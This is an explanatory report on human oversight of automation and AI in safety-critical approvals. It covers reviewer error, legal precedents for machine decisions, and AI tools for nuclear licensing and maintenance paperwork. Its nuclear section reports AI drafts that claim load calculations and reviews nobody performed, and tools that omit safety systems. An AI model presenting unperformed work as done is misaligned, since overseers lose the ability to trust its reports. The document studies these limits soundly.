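If reviewers miss many of a machine's errors, it may be unfair to blame them for the ones that get through. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argued that the nearest human in an automated system may take the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and the company behind it. She named the problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

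One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open, but a control-room light showed only whether the system had signalled the valve to close. The operators believed the valve was shut and cut back the flow of cooling water. Early accounts focused on their mistakes, although the light had misled them.

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. The NTSB gave her distraction as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about their complacency. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She bears some of the blame, because she could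 have braked and did not. But Uber had asked her to watch a machine that almost always works, a task that decades of research had found people do badly.

A GFR could end up in the same position if a contractor's agents sent sixty revisions a day and superiors treated every refusal as a delay. The GFR would still formally have the power to refuse. If an accident followed, the approval letter would bear the GFR's name even though someone else had set the pace.

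### Can a signature make a bad tool look safe?

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, thinks that requiring human oversight can itself do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and argued that people are mostly unable to do what the policies require, for the kinds of reasons found in the experiments. He also argued that the policies make faulty tools acceptable. An agency can adopt an algorithm that it would never let decide alone, promise that a person will check it, and then blame that person when the algorithm fails.

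Green wants to reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that people can oversee it effectively. The public or its representatives would then review the justification and the evidence.

Green was writing about decisions such as whether to jail a defendant before trial, where many people object to the algorithm itself. Few people object in principle to software that checks brake figures. Human sign-off in aviation and nuclear power is also much older than AI, so it wasn't introduced to justify using AI. But his argument does apply when a company buys an AI checker and justifies it by pointing to the existing human signature. A signature that was adequate for drafts arriving slowly from engineers the reviewer knew may not be adequate for a thousand fluent ones, and Green's approach would require the company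 to find out before relying on it.

### Different screens, fewer drafts and separate checks

Designers can make reviewers think before they see the machine's answer. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested several ways of doing this with 199 people, such as asking them to decide first or making them wait for the AI's suggestion. These methods reduced reliance on wrong advice more than ordinary explanations did, but people liked the most effective designs least. For the fuel pump, software could require the mechanic to enter the manual's torque before displaying its own. This would probably work because the mechanic has a definite figure to defend. It may help less with matters of judgement, since the analysts who had taken a side before hearing from their agents often switched.

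Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, suggests instructing an AI agent to state each choice it makes and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. Before signing an analysis, he wants to know how its conclusions would change under the alternatives. An official accepting a risk could ask similar questions, such as who would have to sign if the probability were one grade higher.

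A review screen cannot help an approver who has no time to read it. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that even the company's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. If each of the plant's 1,000 changes deserves half an hour, the reviewer needs 500 hours, or more than twelve full working weeks. A daily limit on approvals would protect that time, and managers could see from the queue that they need more reviewers. DCMA already limits a GFR to six facilities, but one facility that makes heavy use of AI agents could send more drafts than six did before.

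The alternative is to send reviewers fewer drafts, as the Swedish trial did with its second readings. That works only if the sorting software rarely classes a dangerous draft as low-risk, because reviewers would then pay it less attention or never see it.

A separate check can catch what the first reviewer misses. If two reviewers each catch half of the plant's 20 flaws, and their mistakes are unrelated, 5 flaws get through instead of 10. But 8 get through if the second reviewer relies on the first one's signature and catches only 2 of the remaining 10. The student pairs did no better than individuals, so it would be safer for the second reviewer to work from the source documents, without seeing the first reviewer's decision or the AI's summary.

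### Planting errors to count what reviewers miss

An organisation can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by planting flawed drafts among real ones and counting how many the reviewers catch. Pistillo and colleagues propose this for AI companies and note that US law already requires something similar in two settings. The Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' live X-ray displays, and clinical laboratories must process samples whose contents the assessor knows but the laboratory does not. Companies have tested their automated monitors with planted failures, but Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the people who review what those monitors flag.

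Such a test needs fairly few flaws to reveal a serious problem, but more to establish that a reviewer is good. Suppose a reviewer catches 18 of 20 planted flaws. The true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68 to 99 percent. That rules out a reviewer who catches only half, but does not establish that this one catches 90 percent. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is at least 90 percent, the reviewer would have to catch 29 out of 29, because someone who catches exactly 90 percent would manage that less than 5 percent of the time:

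0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047

Adding 29 planted flaws to the plant's 1,000 drafts would also raise the share of flawed drafts from 2 percent to nearly 5 percent. People in Wolfe's experiments found a larger share of targets when targets were more common, so planting flaws might improve detection as well as measure it.

Testing reviewers with planted errors has practical difficulties. A planted draft becomes a valid procedure once signed, so someone must withdraw every one before a crew can use it, whereas a projected gun disappears from the screen. Reviewers who suspect a test may read more carefully than usual, which would overstate how many errors they normally catch. Testers can also plant only the errors they think of. In Lawrence, a tester who knew as little about the sensing lines as the engineers who wrote the work package would never have thought to leave them out.

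## Where does the law already let machines act or approve without a signature each time?

The law does not require a human decision in every case, which matters if people miss many of the errors that machines make. In several hazardous fields, machines already apply pre-approved rules. Most of these machines stop something dangerous, but some grant permission.

### Drone flights near airports

Flying a small drone in the controlled airspace around a US airport requires prior authorisation from air traffic control. When this requirement took effect for commercial drones in August 2016, FAA staff processed every request by hand. Applicants waited 104 days on average, according to the FAA's *Low Altitude Authorization and Notification Capability (LAANC) Concept of Operations* (2020). To clear the backlog, the agency created LAANC, which can authorise a flight in seconds.

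People still make the main safety decision before anyone applies. According to the FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Facility Maps*, controllers and managers at each airport review approach and departure procedures, helicopter traffic and other factors, then set an altitude limit for every square of a grid around the airport. A pilot enters the place, time and altitude of a flight in an app from an FAA-approved company. If the flight would stay within the limit and no other restriction prevents it, the app issues the authorisation once the FAA's computers confirm it.

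In one of the FAA's examples, a pilot wants to photograph a property four miles from San Francisco airport. The map's limit there is 100 feet, so the app can authorise a flight at that height. Another pilot wants to survey a golf course a mile from the airport at Easton, Maryland, where the limit is zero. An air traffic manager has to decide that request, and any other commercial request to fly above the map's limit, up to 400 feet.

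According to the FAA's *Chapter 12. National Programs*, a request expires three hours before the planned start if the manager does not answer, so an unanswered request is never approved. The airport can also rescind an automatic authorisation. The authorisation normally remains valid until the pilot acknowledges the rescission message, so in an urgent case somebody may have to telephone the pilot.

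The app companies only apply limits that FAA staff have set, so the FAA does not regard any of this as delegating its authority to them. The FAA's *Low Altitude Authorization and Notification Capability (LAANC) USS Performance Rules* (2023) require the companies to pass tests and use map data no more than 24 hours old. The FAA suspends a company that breaks the core authorisation rules. Each authorisation names the pilot, who remains responsible for the safety of the flight, but the FAA would be at fault if a controller had set a limit too high.

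The designers were more cautious about free text. Notices to pilots can announce temporary restrictions in ordinary prose, sometimes with complicated references to other regulations. The FAA warned the companies that some of these notices are difficult to process with software, and advised them to link to the official sources as a backup, even if their apps also process the notices automatically. It is then up to the pilot to read the notices.

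### Destroying a rocket

For decades, a safety officer on the ground watched each rocket's track and sent a radio command to destroy it if it went astray. An autonomous flight safety system makes that decision on board. It compares the rocket's position, speed and condition with limits fixed before launch, and ends the flight if the rocket crosses one. SpaceX's Falcon 9 first flew with such a system as its primary safeguard in February 2017.

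The launch company writes the limits and describes them, with their numerical criteria, in its application for an FAA licence. The applicable rules are in 14 CFR Part 450, which has governed all new launch licensing since March 2026, according to the FAA (2026). Under section 450.108, in eCFR's *§ 450.101 Safety criteria*, the safety system must abort the flight in any of these situations:

- Valid data show that the rocket has crossed a limit.
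- The rocket is approaching conditions that could disable the safety system, and flying on might take it across a limit.
- The tracking data are invalid, and flying on might take it across a limit.

A human mission director gives final approval for the launch. After that, no one has to approve the rocket's destruction. The FAA's *Flight Abort Rule Development* (2021) says it is "critically important" to define the abort rules clearly before flight, because there may be no time to argue about them afterwards.

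The rule for missing data can lead to the destruction of a healthy rocket. In May 2017, safety officials ended the first flight of Rocket Lab's Electron although the rocket was flying normally. They had lost its data because a contractor had misconfigured equipment on the ground. A machine following the same rule would also have ended the flight. Nobody was hurt, and the rule is meant to favour losing a rocket over endangering people.

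Destroying a rocket can put the public at greater overall risk than letting it continue, because the debris has to land somewhere. The company must therefore design its limits to avoid aborts in those cases.

The required reliability depends on the harm that a failure could do. If a foreseeable failure would cause more than 0.01 casualties on average in areas the company does not control, the safety system needs a design reliability of 0.999 with 95 percent confidence. To show this by testing alone, engineers would need 2,995 successful tests without a failure:

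0.999²⁹⁹⁵ ≈ 0.05

In practice they combine tests with design and analysis. For safety-critical software, a team independent of the developers must do the testing, and nobody may approve their own work.

Even a correct automated decision may not have the intended effect. On 20 April 2023, SpaceX's Starship left its planned course over the Gulf coast of Texas, and its autonomous system issued the destruct command. The rocket took nearly a minute to break up, according to Elon Musk, the company's chief executive (cited in Fortune, 2023). Although software had made the decision, SpaceX had to answer for it. The FAA (2023) required the company to investigate. The company's report listed 63 corrective actions, including more analysis and testing of the safety system, and SpaceX had to provide evidence of these corrections when it applied to fly again.

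### Shutting down a reactor

Automatic shutdown is the oldest of these precedents and probably the least controversial. When pressure, temperature or another reading goes out of range, a reactor's trip system inserts control rods into the core to stop the chain reaction. A US design criterion, summarised by the NRC (2013), requires the protection system to start automatically so that foreseeable disturbances do not push the fuel past its design limits.

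People choose the settings in advance. The technical specifications rule in the eCFR requires the company to choose them so that automatic action corrects the problem before the reactor exceeds a safety limit. In a typical pressurised water reactor, the cooling water is at about 2,235 pounds per square inch, the reactor trips at about 2,385, and the safety limit is 2,735. The gap between the trip setting and the safety limit allows for instrument error and for pressure that keeps rising while the rods fall. The main settings are part of the licence, so the company generally cannot change them without the NRC's approval.

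A reactor trip system usually has several sensors for each reading and trips when at least two of them agree, so one faulty instrument neither stops the reactor nor prevents a shutdown. In most designs, electricity holds the control rods up, so they drop if the power fails. The NRC reviews the whole chain from sensors to actuators, including any software, under *Section 7.2. Reactor Trip System*.

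The law gives machines much less freedom to restart a system than to shut it down. If a reactor exceeds a safety limit, the company must shut it down and may not resume operation until the NRC authorises it.

Automatic systems can fail without people noticing. On 25 February 1983, the trip system at the Salem 1 reactor in New Jersey detected a problem and signalled a shutdown, but both circuit breakers stuck. An operator shut the reactor down by hand about half a minute later. Investigators then discovered that the breakers had also failed three days earlier. That time, an operator had shut the reactor down by hand at almost the same moment as the automatic signal, so the staff assumed the automatic system had worked and restarted the plant.

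The NRC evaluated the plant before letting it restart, investigated the events and set up a task force to examine what they meant for other reactors. It also fined the owner $850,000. It later required extra protection against such failures. Boiling water reactors, for example, must have a separate system that can stop the reaction by injecting a boron solution, according to the eCFR.

### Letting a tool replace a check

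Aircraft makers also rely on software to check other software. The main standard for onboard software, DO-178C, requires many reviews and tests. A companion standard, DO-330, covers the tools developers use for this work. RTCA, a US standards body, published both in December 2011, and the FAA accepts them as a way to meet its rules.

A tool needs qualification if it eliminates, reduces or automates a required process and nobody verifies its output in the way the standard specifies. For example, a company writing software to control a business jet's brakes may generate the code with an unqualified program if engineers then review and test that code in full. To rely on the program and skip some of that work, the company must first qualify it.

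How much evidence this takes depends on what the tool does and how much harm a failure of the aircraft's software could cause. DO-330 has five qualification levels, of which level 1 is the strictest:

| Worst effect of a failure in the aircraft's software | Tool writes part of the software | Tool does one check and also justifies skipping other work | Tool does one check only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 1 | 4 | 5 |
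| Hazardous | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Major | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Minor | 4 | 5 | 5 |

A brake failure could be catastrophic, so the program that writes the brake code would need level 1. Its developers would have to work about as rigorously as if the program were going to fly. A tool that only checks the code against the company's coding rules would need level 5. The tool would need level 4 if the company also used the results to justify dropping a separate set of tests.

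At level 5, the company specifies what the tool must do in its project and shows by testing that it does. This covers only that use, and the company must reassess the tool if it installs a new version or wants to use it for something else. The company seeking approval for the aircraft must produce the evidence, even if it bought the tool.

The table sets lower requirements for checking tools because a missed error does harm only if someone has already made one. That is sensible when people write the code and a separate program checks it, but less reassuring when one AI model does both, because the model may miss the errors it tends to make, as in Ghanem's formula. DO-330 does not govern maintenance or test procedures, but a company could apply its method to them. The company would then have to specify what an AI reviewer must detect, which is much harder than listing coding rules.

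### When a computer decides for a minister

Ministers cannot read every decision their departments make, and some statutes allow computers to make decisions. Section 495A of Australia's Migration Act 1958 lets the immigration minister arrange for computer programs under the minister's control to make decisions such as granting visas, and the law treats those decisions as the minister's own.

The minister is answerable for the program's decision even though no person considered it, and the program does not become an official. If the program was not working correctly, section 495B lets the minister replace its decision with one more favourable to the applicant.

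Parliament added these provisions in 2001. The government said that programs would apply simple, objective criteria and that officials would continue to make decisions requiring discretion. Section 495A contains no such limit, but section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act allows a fully automated decision only where another law permits it and the authority has no discretion or room for judgement.

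A pre-approved rule needs more scrutiny than any single decision made under it, because an error in even a simple rule can affect every case it covers. Between 2015 and 2019, an Australian scheme known as Robodebt used largely automated calculations to demand repayment of welfare benefits. It often spread a person's annual income from tax records evenly over the year. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and then lost their job would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including while unemployed and claiming benefits. The government unlawfully raised about A$1.76 billion in debts against some 433,000 people. A careless official might have made the same mistake in a few cases, but the scheme repeated it across the country.

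### A letter that was not a decision

*Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) shows what can happen without a statute like section 495A. Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office a large sum, including interest. In December 2014, an official entered details into a computer template, which produced a letter in the Deputy Commissioner's name. The letter offered to accept about A$839,000 and stated that this included the interest. Pintarich paid on time. The office then demanded more interest, saying it had never decided to waive it.

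The Full Federal Court ruled for the tax office by two judges to one. The majority held that a decision ordinarily requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion. The letter expressed a conclusion, but no official had reached it. The High Court declined to hear an appeal.

Justice Duncan Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal idea of a decision has to keep up with technology and that an official should not be able to disown a letter sent in the official's name. His view seems fairer to Pintarich, who could not have known what anyone at the tax office had been thinking. It would also give agencies a stronger reason to check what their computers send.

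The case does not bind American courts, but it should worry defence contractors. Suppose a GFR's office installed software that issued approval letters in the GFR's name, and an $80 million aircraft crashed on a flight the software had approved. The government could argue that the GFR never approved the flight, which would leave the contractor liable for the aircraft. The contractor might reply that it had relied on an official letter, but US courts are often unsympathetic to that argument. In *Federal Crop Insurance Corp. v. Merrill* (1947), the Supreme Court held that farmers could not rely on a mistaken assurance that a federal agency had insured their wheat, because the regulations excluded that wheat from coverage.

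Under the majority's test, a GFR who knowingly signed sixty revisions without reading them would probably still have made sixty decisions, because the GFR meant to approve them, whereas nobody at the tax office had meant to waive the interest. An approval can therefore involve the mental process needed to make it legally valid and still be unsafe.

### What an AI reviewer of procedures would lack

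These precedents show that safety law does not always require a human decision on each case. They give much less support for letting an AI approve written procedures. An FAA framework for aircraft automation treats particular tasks as automated, rather than the whole aircraft, and the approval criteria are expected to differ by type of task. A regulator should likewise ask exactly what an AI reviewer would be deciding.

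Existing machines mostly work from a few well-defined inputs. LAANC needs a place, a time and an altitude, and a trip system needs readings from known instruments. An engine-run procedure is free text, and its safety also depends on the manuals it cites, the condition of the ramp and any steps the author forgot. Current language models can read such text far better than the software available when the FAA warned about notices to pilots. But they cannot read information they aren't given, and the work package in Lawrence did not mention the sensing lines.

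It is also hard to write the rule that people would approve in advance. Anyone can check whether 90 feet is below a limit of 100. But a GFR who authorised a program to "approve any procedure that is safe" would not have approved a real rule, because deciding what is safe is the GFR's whole job. The program would be exercising the kind of judgement that German law reserves for officials.

The lack of a clear rule makes testing harder. Engineers can simulate thousands of stray rockets and know in each case whether the safety system ought to act. They could test an AI reviewer on thousands of old procedures, and it might well find more flaws than human reviewers do, but they could score it only on flaws that somebody had already recognised. A good score would be useful evidence, but it would not show how the reviewer would handle a new hazard.

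The consequences of a mistake differ too. When a trip system acts wrongly, the plant usually loses some electricity production, but if an AI reviewer wrongly approves a procedure, crews may follow it on every job until someone notices the flaw. LAANC, like an AI reviewer, gives permission rather than moving anything to a safer state, but each authorisation covers one drone for a limited time, in airspace that controllers have already judged suitable.

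The precedents therefore support letting an AI reviewer block a draft more than letting it approve one. If the reviewer wrongly blocks a four-engine run, the test team loses half a day. But blocking can also be unsafe when a revision corrects a dangerous procedure, because the crew may keep using the old one while they wait.

Regulators already let software authorise drone flights and destroy rockets, but a company can use those precedents to argue for automatic approval only if its task has similarly narrow inputs, a rule that people can check in advance, thorough tests and tolerable mistakes. Checking that a procedure cites the current edition of a manual might qualify, but deciding whether chocks will hold an aircraft on ice would not. To automate that decision, the company would need separate evidence that its AI could make it safely, and probably a change in the contract or the law.

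## How far do current proposals to automate procedure approval go?

Companies and government laboratories are testing AI on the documents behind safety-critical sign-offs, especially in US nuclear power. Most of their tools search for evidence or write a first draft, and a person still decides. Two proposals go further. One company wants AI to work through most of a 50.59 review, and a cost estimate from Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, lists two approvals among the steps AI could take over.

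### Nuclearn and the 50.59 review

Nuclearn, an AI company, reports that more than 65 reactors worldwide have its software. In a September 2025 presentation to the NRC, *Automating 50.59s with AI*, its chief executive, Bradley Fox, asked whether AI could carry out an entire 50.59 review. His answer depended on the stage of the review.

| Stage | Relative volume | For people | For AI | Fox's verdict |
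|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does section 50.59 apply? | 100 | Easy | Moderate | Deployable today |
| Screening | 10 | Moderate | Easier | Deployable today |
| Evaluation (the eight questions) | 1 | Difficult | Difficult | Possible, but hard to make rigorous enough |

The applicability question is easy for experienced engineers, who know at once, for example, that a change to the guards' patrol route falls under the security plan. An AI system has to work this out by going through other regulations, telling similar documents apart and finding the latest version of each.

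Nuclearn therefore divides the work into small pieces. A single applicability determination takes more than 20 steps and more than 80 calls to a language model. One AI agent identifies the relevant technical specifications, another searches the safety analysis report and a third assesses the technical content. A fourth looks for oversights, as an independent verifier at a plant would. Fox reasons that models answer narrow questions more accurately than broad ones.

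Dividing the work also creates more places for something to go wrong. If all 80 answers had to be right, and each had an independent 99 percent chance of being right, the whole chain would succeed less than half the time:

0.99⁸⁰ ≈ 0.45

At 99.9 percent accuracy per answer, the figure rises to 92 percent. In practice, some wrong answers would not affect the conclusion, and the fourth agent should catch some of those that would. Only testing can show how many it catches, and Fox's slides give no error rate for any stage.

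To show why a simpler approach fails, Fox presented a screening by Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model from 2025. The input was a report that the Waterford 3 plant in Louisiana had missed a turbine valve test in June 2016 because of a notice from the grid operator. The model produced four screening questions, and Fox objected that NEI 96-07, the industry guidance, has only two. The guidance does ask two main questions, but it treats equipment, procedures and calculation methods separately under the first, so the model's four questions cover much the same ground. More fundamentally, a missed test may not be a proposed change, in which case there was nothing to screen. Anthropic has since released much stronger models, so the example is poor evidence of what AI can do in December 2026.

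Fox's example of a full evaluation is a proposal at Waterford 3 to change the computer code that calculates how much neutron radiation reaches parts of the reactor. To answer the eight questions, an engineer had to follow a chain of technical documents to a precedent at another plant, Catawba, and understand the terms on which the NRC had licensed that plant. Some evaluations also need new engineering calculations. Fox rated the AI's technical rigour at this stage as "maybe" satisfactory, but thought the AI would definitely speed up an engineer's research.

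The first two stages are easier to automate, and automating only those would still cover 110 of every 111 decisions. But automating them is not necessarily safer than automating the evaluation, because a wrong answer at either stage can end the review, and the plant then makes the change without anyone asking the eight questions. Suppose a plant considers 1,000 changes, of which 10 need a full evaluation, and the AI wrongly stops 5 percent of such changes at each of the first two stages. About 90 percent of the ten (0.95 × 0.95) would reach evaluation, so about one would not.

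Fox mainly proposed AI that researches and recommends. He included management review among the human checks that also work for AI, but did not specify who would sign the result. Whoever signed, the licence holder would remain answerable for a change that should have gone to the NRC.

### An invented calculation

If an evaluation shows that a change needs the NRC's approval, the company must apply for a licence amendment. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Interpret Technical Specifications* (Mapes, Al Rashdan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could draft the application. It focused on power uprates, which let an existing reactor produce more power, and tried to recreate the application for the Farley plant in Alabama using other plants' applications as examples.

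The AI drafted a section of the application on the mechanisms that move the control rods, and an expert found the wording mostly acceptable. But according to the draft, updated loads were within the allowable limits, although nobody had calculated those loads. The draft also gave the temperature of the water entering the reactor as 554.2°F instead of 541.1°F. The researchers then added a search of Farley's own documents, but it missed the correct temperature. The new draft gave 553.8°F and described another review that nobody had done.

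A reviewer can correct the temperature by looking it up. The invented calculation is more dangerous because the plant's documents may contain nothing that contradicts it. The reviewer would have to ask to see it, and the Ministry of Defence's team should have made the same kind of request about the Nimrod's open hazards.

In February 2025 the researchers also asked five AI systems for the design pressure of reactor containments, the structures that hold in radioactive material. The six questions covered 11 reactors. One system, which spent about eight minutes researching each question, got all six right, and the others got between two and four. But the researchers got wrong answers when they added the unit, "in psig", to the question about the Braidwood plant.

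*AI for Interpreting Nuclear Power Plant Documents for Power Uprates* (Mapes, Giraud and colleagues, 2025) traced errors like these to their causes. In one case, the search had returned a generic template instead of Farley's own safety report, so the model answered 55 psig when the correct figure was 54. In another, the model expanded MSLB ("main steam line break") as "minor stationary leak".

The first team measured how closely the AI's text resembled the original 144-page main attachment to Farley's application, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Giving the best system matching sections from other plants raised its average score from 0.26 to 0.39. This is a real improvement in drafting, but a single wrong temperature barely changes the result, so the score cannot show whether a draft is fit to sign. The researchers expected a person to verify every such statement before the company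 submitted it.

### Safety analyses in a day

These models are now old, and there is some evidence that newer ones make fewer such errors. The evidence comes from the National Reactor Innovation Center, a Department of Energy (DOE) programme based at the Idaho laboratory. Before a test reactor can operate at a DOE site, the department must approve a documented safety analysis, which describes the hazards and how the operator will control them.

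In *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis*, Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues (2026) used a Microsoft tool to draft one chapter of a documented safety analysis for a hypothetical gas-cooled reactor in a real test facility. The tool ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024, because no newer generation of models had yet been approved for the government's secure cloud.

Safety analysts who reviewed the chapter found that it described systems this reactor does not have, such as boric acid control. The draft also gave the reactor's power as 600 megawatts, although the facility can hold reactors of no more than 20 megawatts, and it included parts of the AI agents' conversations with each other. Even so, the analysts estimated that starting from this draft would save about half the time needed to write the document by hand, though the researchers did not time the work.

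The researchers then gave the same prompt for one section to two newer models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and scored all three drafts out of 5 for accuracy, technical detail, completeness and citations. The GPT-4o tool averaged 2.5, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.3, and Sonnet 4.6 averaged 5. The GPT-4o tool had put the building's leakage limit at 10,500 cubic centimetres per second, nearly double the correct 5,500, while both newer models gave the correct limit.

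GPT-5.2 also got full marks for accuracy, but its draft left out the reactor protection system, which shuts the reactor down in an emergency. A reviewer who checked every sentence in that draft might therefore have found nothing wrong, as with the work package in Lawrence that omitted the sensing lines. One section is too small a sample to rank models, but it suggests that reviewers of newer models' drafts should spend more time looking for omissions.

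Sinha Roy, Petrovic and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis*, had planned a more demanding test. They intended to compare the AI's version with an analysis that DOE had already approved, and then have DOE staff conduct a mock review. The comparison was impractical because the team used a newer template that had no public examples.

*The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (Nuclear News, 2026) reports that a tool from Everstar, another AI company, wrote a 208-page chapter of an NRC licence application in about a day. DOE estimated that a team would normally need four to six weeks. An expert judged the result "consistent with what would be expected of a Revision 0 document", meaning a first version that others will revise.

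DOE acknowledged that the tool sometimes confused a safety limit with a normal operating range. In a typical pressurised water reactor, it could confuse the pressure limit of 2,735 pounds per square inch with the normal operating pressure of about 2,235. Both numbers would appear in the source documents, so a citation alone would not reveal the mistake.

DOE wants AI to write the drafts and experts to refine and review them. The time saved will depend heavily on how closely the experts read. At five minutes a page, one reviewer would need more than 17 hours to read 208 pages, and reviewers who had not written the text might well need longer.

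### AI at the regulator

The NRC is also using AI in its own reviews. Nakanishi's *Use of Artificial Intelligence for Power Uprate Reviews* described SimplifAI, a tool the agency built for its staff. A power uprate review covers about 120 technical areas and involves 17 technical branches, and the NRC aims to finish each one in under 12 months. The tool summarises applications and checks whether they contain the required elements. Staff are also working on uses for technical reviewers, such as comparing an application with precedents and with questions the agency asked about earlier applications.

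SimplifAI can also sort the sections of an application into three bins, giving a reason for each placement, under the NRC's guidance on matching the depth of a review to the issue. The sorting is only a recommendation, but it could influence the outcome more than a summary would. A section wrongly placed in the least demanding bin may get only a brief human review, and the final approval would look the same as one that followed a week of review by a specialist.

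Nakanishi, who heads an NRC licensing branch, insisted that the tool must remain an aid, with a human in the loop. Flanders's *FY26 Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* listed similar uses that the agency was introducing or developing, including licence renewals, inspection preparation and first drafts of documents.

If applicants and the NRC both use AI, their tools may share weaknesses. Everstar's tool had access to the NRC's public document library, which holds the past applications and questions that NRC reviewers also rely on. An issue that nobody raised in twenty earlier applications could be missing from both the new draft and the AI's comparison with precedent. In Ghanem's formula, such shared omissions would increase the covariance between the drafter's errors and the checker's misses.

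A project at Argonne National Laboratory would use AI agents as intermediaries between the NRC and applicants to resolve routine interactions. *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews* (Dave, 2026) analysed more than 1,200 documents from applications for advanced reactors and found that 95 percent of the interactions between the NRC and applicants raised no issue that blocked progress.

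Dave's provisional figures for a whole licensing review are $28 million and 15 months, against about $500 million and seven years for the small-reactor developer NuScale. That would cut the time by 82 percent, but Dave's conclusion gives a reduction of 65 percent, presumably from a different baseline. The harder problem is that the agents would have to recognise the other 5 percent as they arose, whereas the analysis identified them afterwards. The NRC would still issue the licence, but its staff might never see a question that an agent had wrongly treated as routine.

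### Searching a defence safety case

In defence, the engineering company AtkinsRéalis has built a more limited tool, the Digital Safety Case. Its AI agents search design documents and operating procedures for evidence that supports each safety claim, and the tool reports a gap when they find none. Engineers decide whether the evidence is good enough. Robert Smithies, who leads the company's AI work, told Powell in an interview for the British computing institute BCS that the tool neither generates content nor makes decisions.

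The company first tried the tool on mock nuclear safety cases, which were easier to obtain, and then on defence cases on its clients' own systems. The team tested how well the AI could find evidence and classify the strength of the arguments. Anna Lewis, the company's head of data and AI solutions, said safety engineers had reported saving about 20 percent of their time. The figure is the vendor's, and the interview includes no rate for how often the tool misses evidence or accepts weak evidence.

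A tool like this might have helped the ministry's team and QinetiQ with the Nimrod safety case, because an automatic list of claims without evidence would have been hard to overlook. It would have made little difference to BAE Systems, whose representatives already knew about the open hazards. A Government Flight Representative could use such a tool to find the brake data behind a four-engine-run procedure, but would still decide whether to approve the procedure.

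### Two approvals in a cost estimate

The most ambitious proposal, from the Idaho laboratory, is *Scalable Methods to Automate Manual Work Management Activities Using Artificial Intelligence* (Al Rashdan, Giraud and colleagues, 2024). It estimates how much AI could save on the paperwork for maintenance at a nuclear plant. The researchers divided the process into steps, estimated how long people spend on each, valued that time at $200 an hour, and judged which steps AI could perform. They concluded that automating 131 steps could save $14.5 million per reactor each year.

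| Phase | Current annual cost | Maximum saving | Share saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening reported problems | $1.53 million | $0.88 million | 57.6% |
| Scoping the work | $2.50 million | $2.13 million | 85.2% |
| Planning | $7.79 million | $7.72 million | 99.1% |
| Scheduling | $1.96 million | $1.32 million | 67.2% |
| Execution | $4.45 million | $1.78 million | 40.1% |
| Review afterwards | $0.16 million | $0.14 million | 84.4% |
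| Sum of the phases | $18.39 million | $13.97 million | 76.0% |

The savings add up to about $14 million, roughly $500,000 less than the headline figure. The 131 steps are all the steps the researchers mapped, including 20 for which they expected no saving, such as meetings and risk screening. They considered risk screening too risky and complex to automate effectively.

Two of the steps are approvals. In the first, supervisors or representatives of the groups affected by a job review its work package (the instructions and permits) and decide whether it is ready to use. The researchers assumed that four people spend five minutes each on a package, and that one package in ten needs another hour of discussion. That averages 26 minutes per package, or about $867,000 a year for 10,000 packages. In the automated version, AI compares the package with the relevant policies and procedures, answers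 yes or no, and identifies any changes needed. The estimate counts the whole $867,000 as a saving.

The second approval comes after the job, when a maintenance supervisor confirms that the crew has finished and documented the work. This approval costs $425,000 a year, and the researchers thought AI could save 81 percent of it. Together the two approvals account for about $1.2 million of the estimated savings.

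The first of these would be automated approval if nobody else decided on each package. But the researchers calculated the largest possible saving and counted most steps as fully automated, even where AI would only speed up a person's review. They did not test an AI that approves work packages or argue that the law would allow one. Many packages contain instructions for safety-related work, and Appendix B requires authorised personnel to review and approve those instructions.

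The researchers tested the kind of AI review that approval would depend on. They gave 100 entries from operators' logs to Phi-3 mini, a small Microsoft model, and asked whether each described an equipment failure. With an expert's prompt, it scored 76 percent on a measure that penalises both missed failures and false alarms. Adding several pages of official definitions slightly lowered the score, which is a concern because a package reviewer's job is mostly following detailed rules. A current model would probably do much better, but the 99.1 percent figure for planning was a forecast about tools the researchers considered unready.

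### Why automate approval at all?

The present system takes a lot of time and money. According to the Idaho test plan by Sinha Roy and colleagues, the NRC's review of NuScale's application took more than 250,000 staff hours and covered about two million pages. Based on the figures in the maintenance estimate, paperwork and preparation cost about $1,800 per work package, before anyone does the job itself. Much of the time goes on finding documents and copying from them, which leaves engineers less time to think about what might go wrong.

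Delay can also be dangerous, since operators keep using the old pump procedure while the revision awaits review. Automation can make such waits much shorter, as LAANC did for drone pilots. But LAANC applies altitude limits that people set in advance, and nobody has set comparable limits for most written procedures.

Consistency is another advantage, at least in principle. Two engineers may screen the same change differently, while software can follow the same 20 steps for every change and record each step. But the same steps can still produce different answers. The Braidwood question showed that a small change in wording can alter a model's response, and Sinha Roy and colleagues noted that their tool's output was not reproducible. Even a consistent model may repeat the same error, as the Robodebt calculations did, and misread the same exemption at every plant that uses it.

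Fatigue is probably the strongest argument for automation. By Fox's ratios, about 900 of every 1,000 applicability determinations end the review, so the person doing them rarely finds a change that needs further review. People are bad at spotting rare things, as Wolfe's image searches showed. Boredom does not affect software, and if it handled the routine cases well, engineers could give more attention to the few that need a full evaluation.

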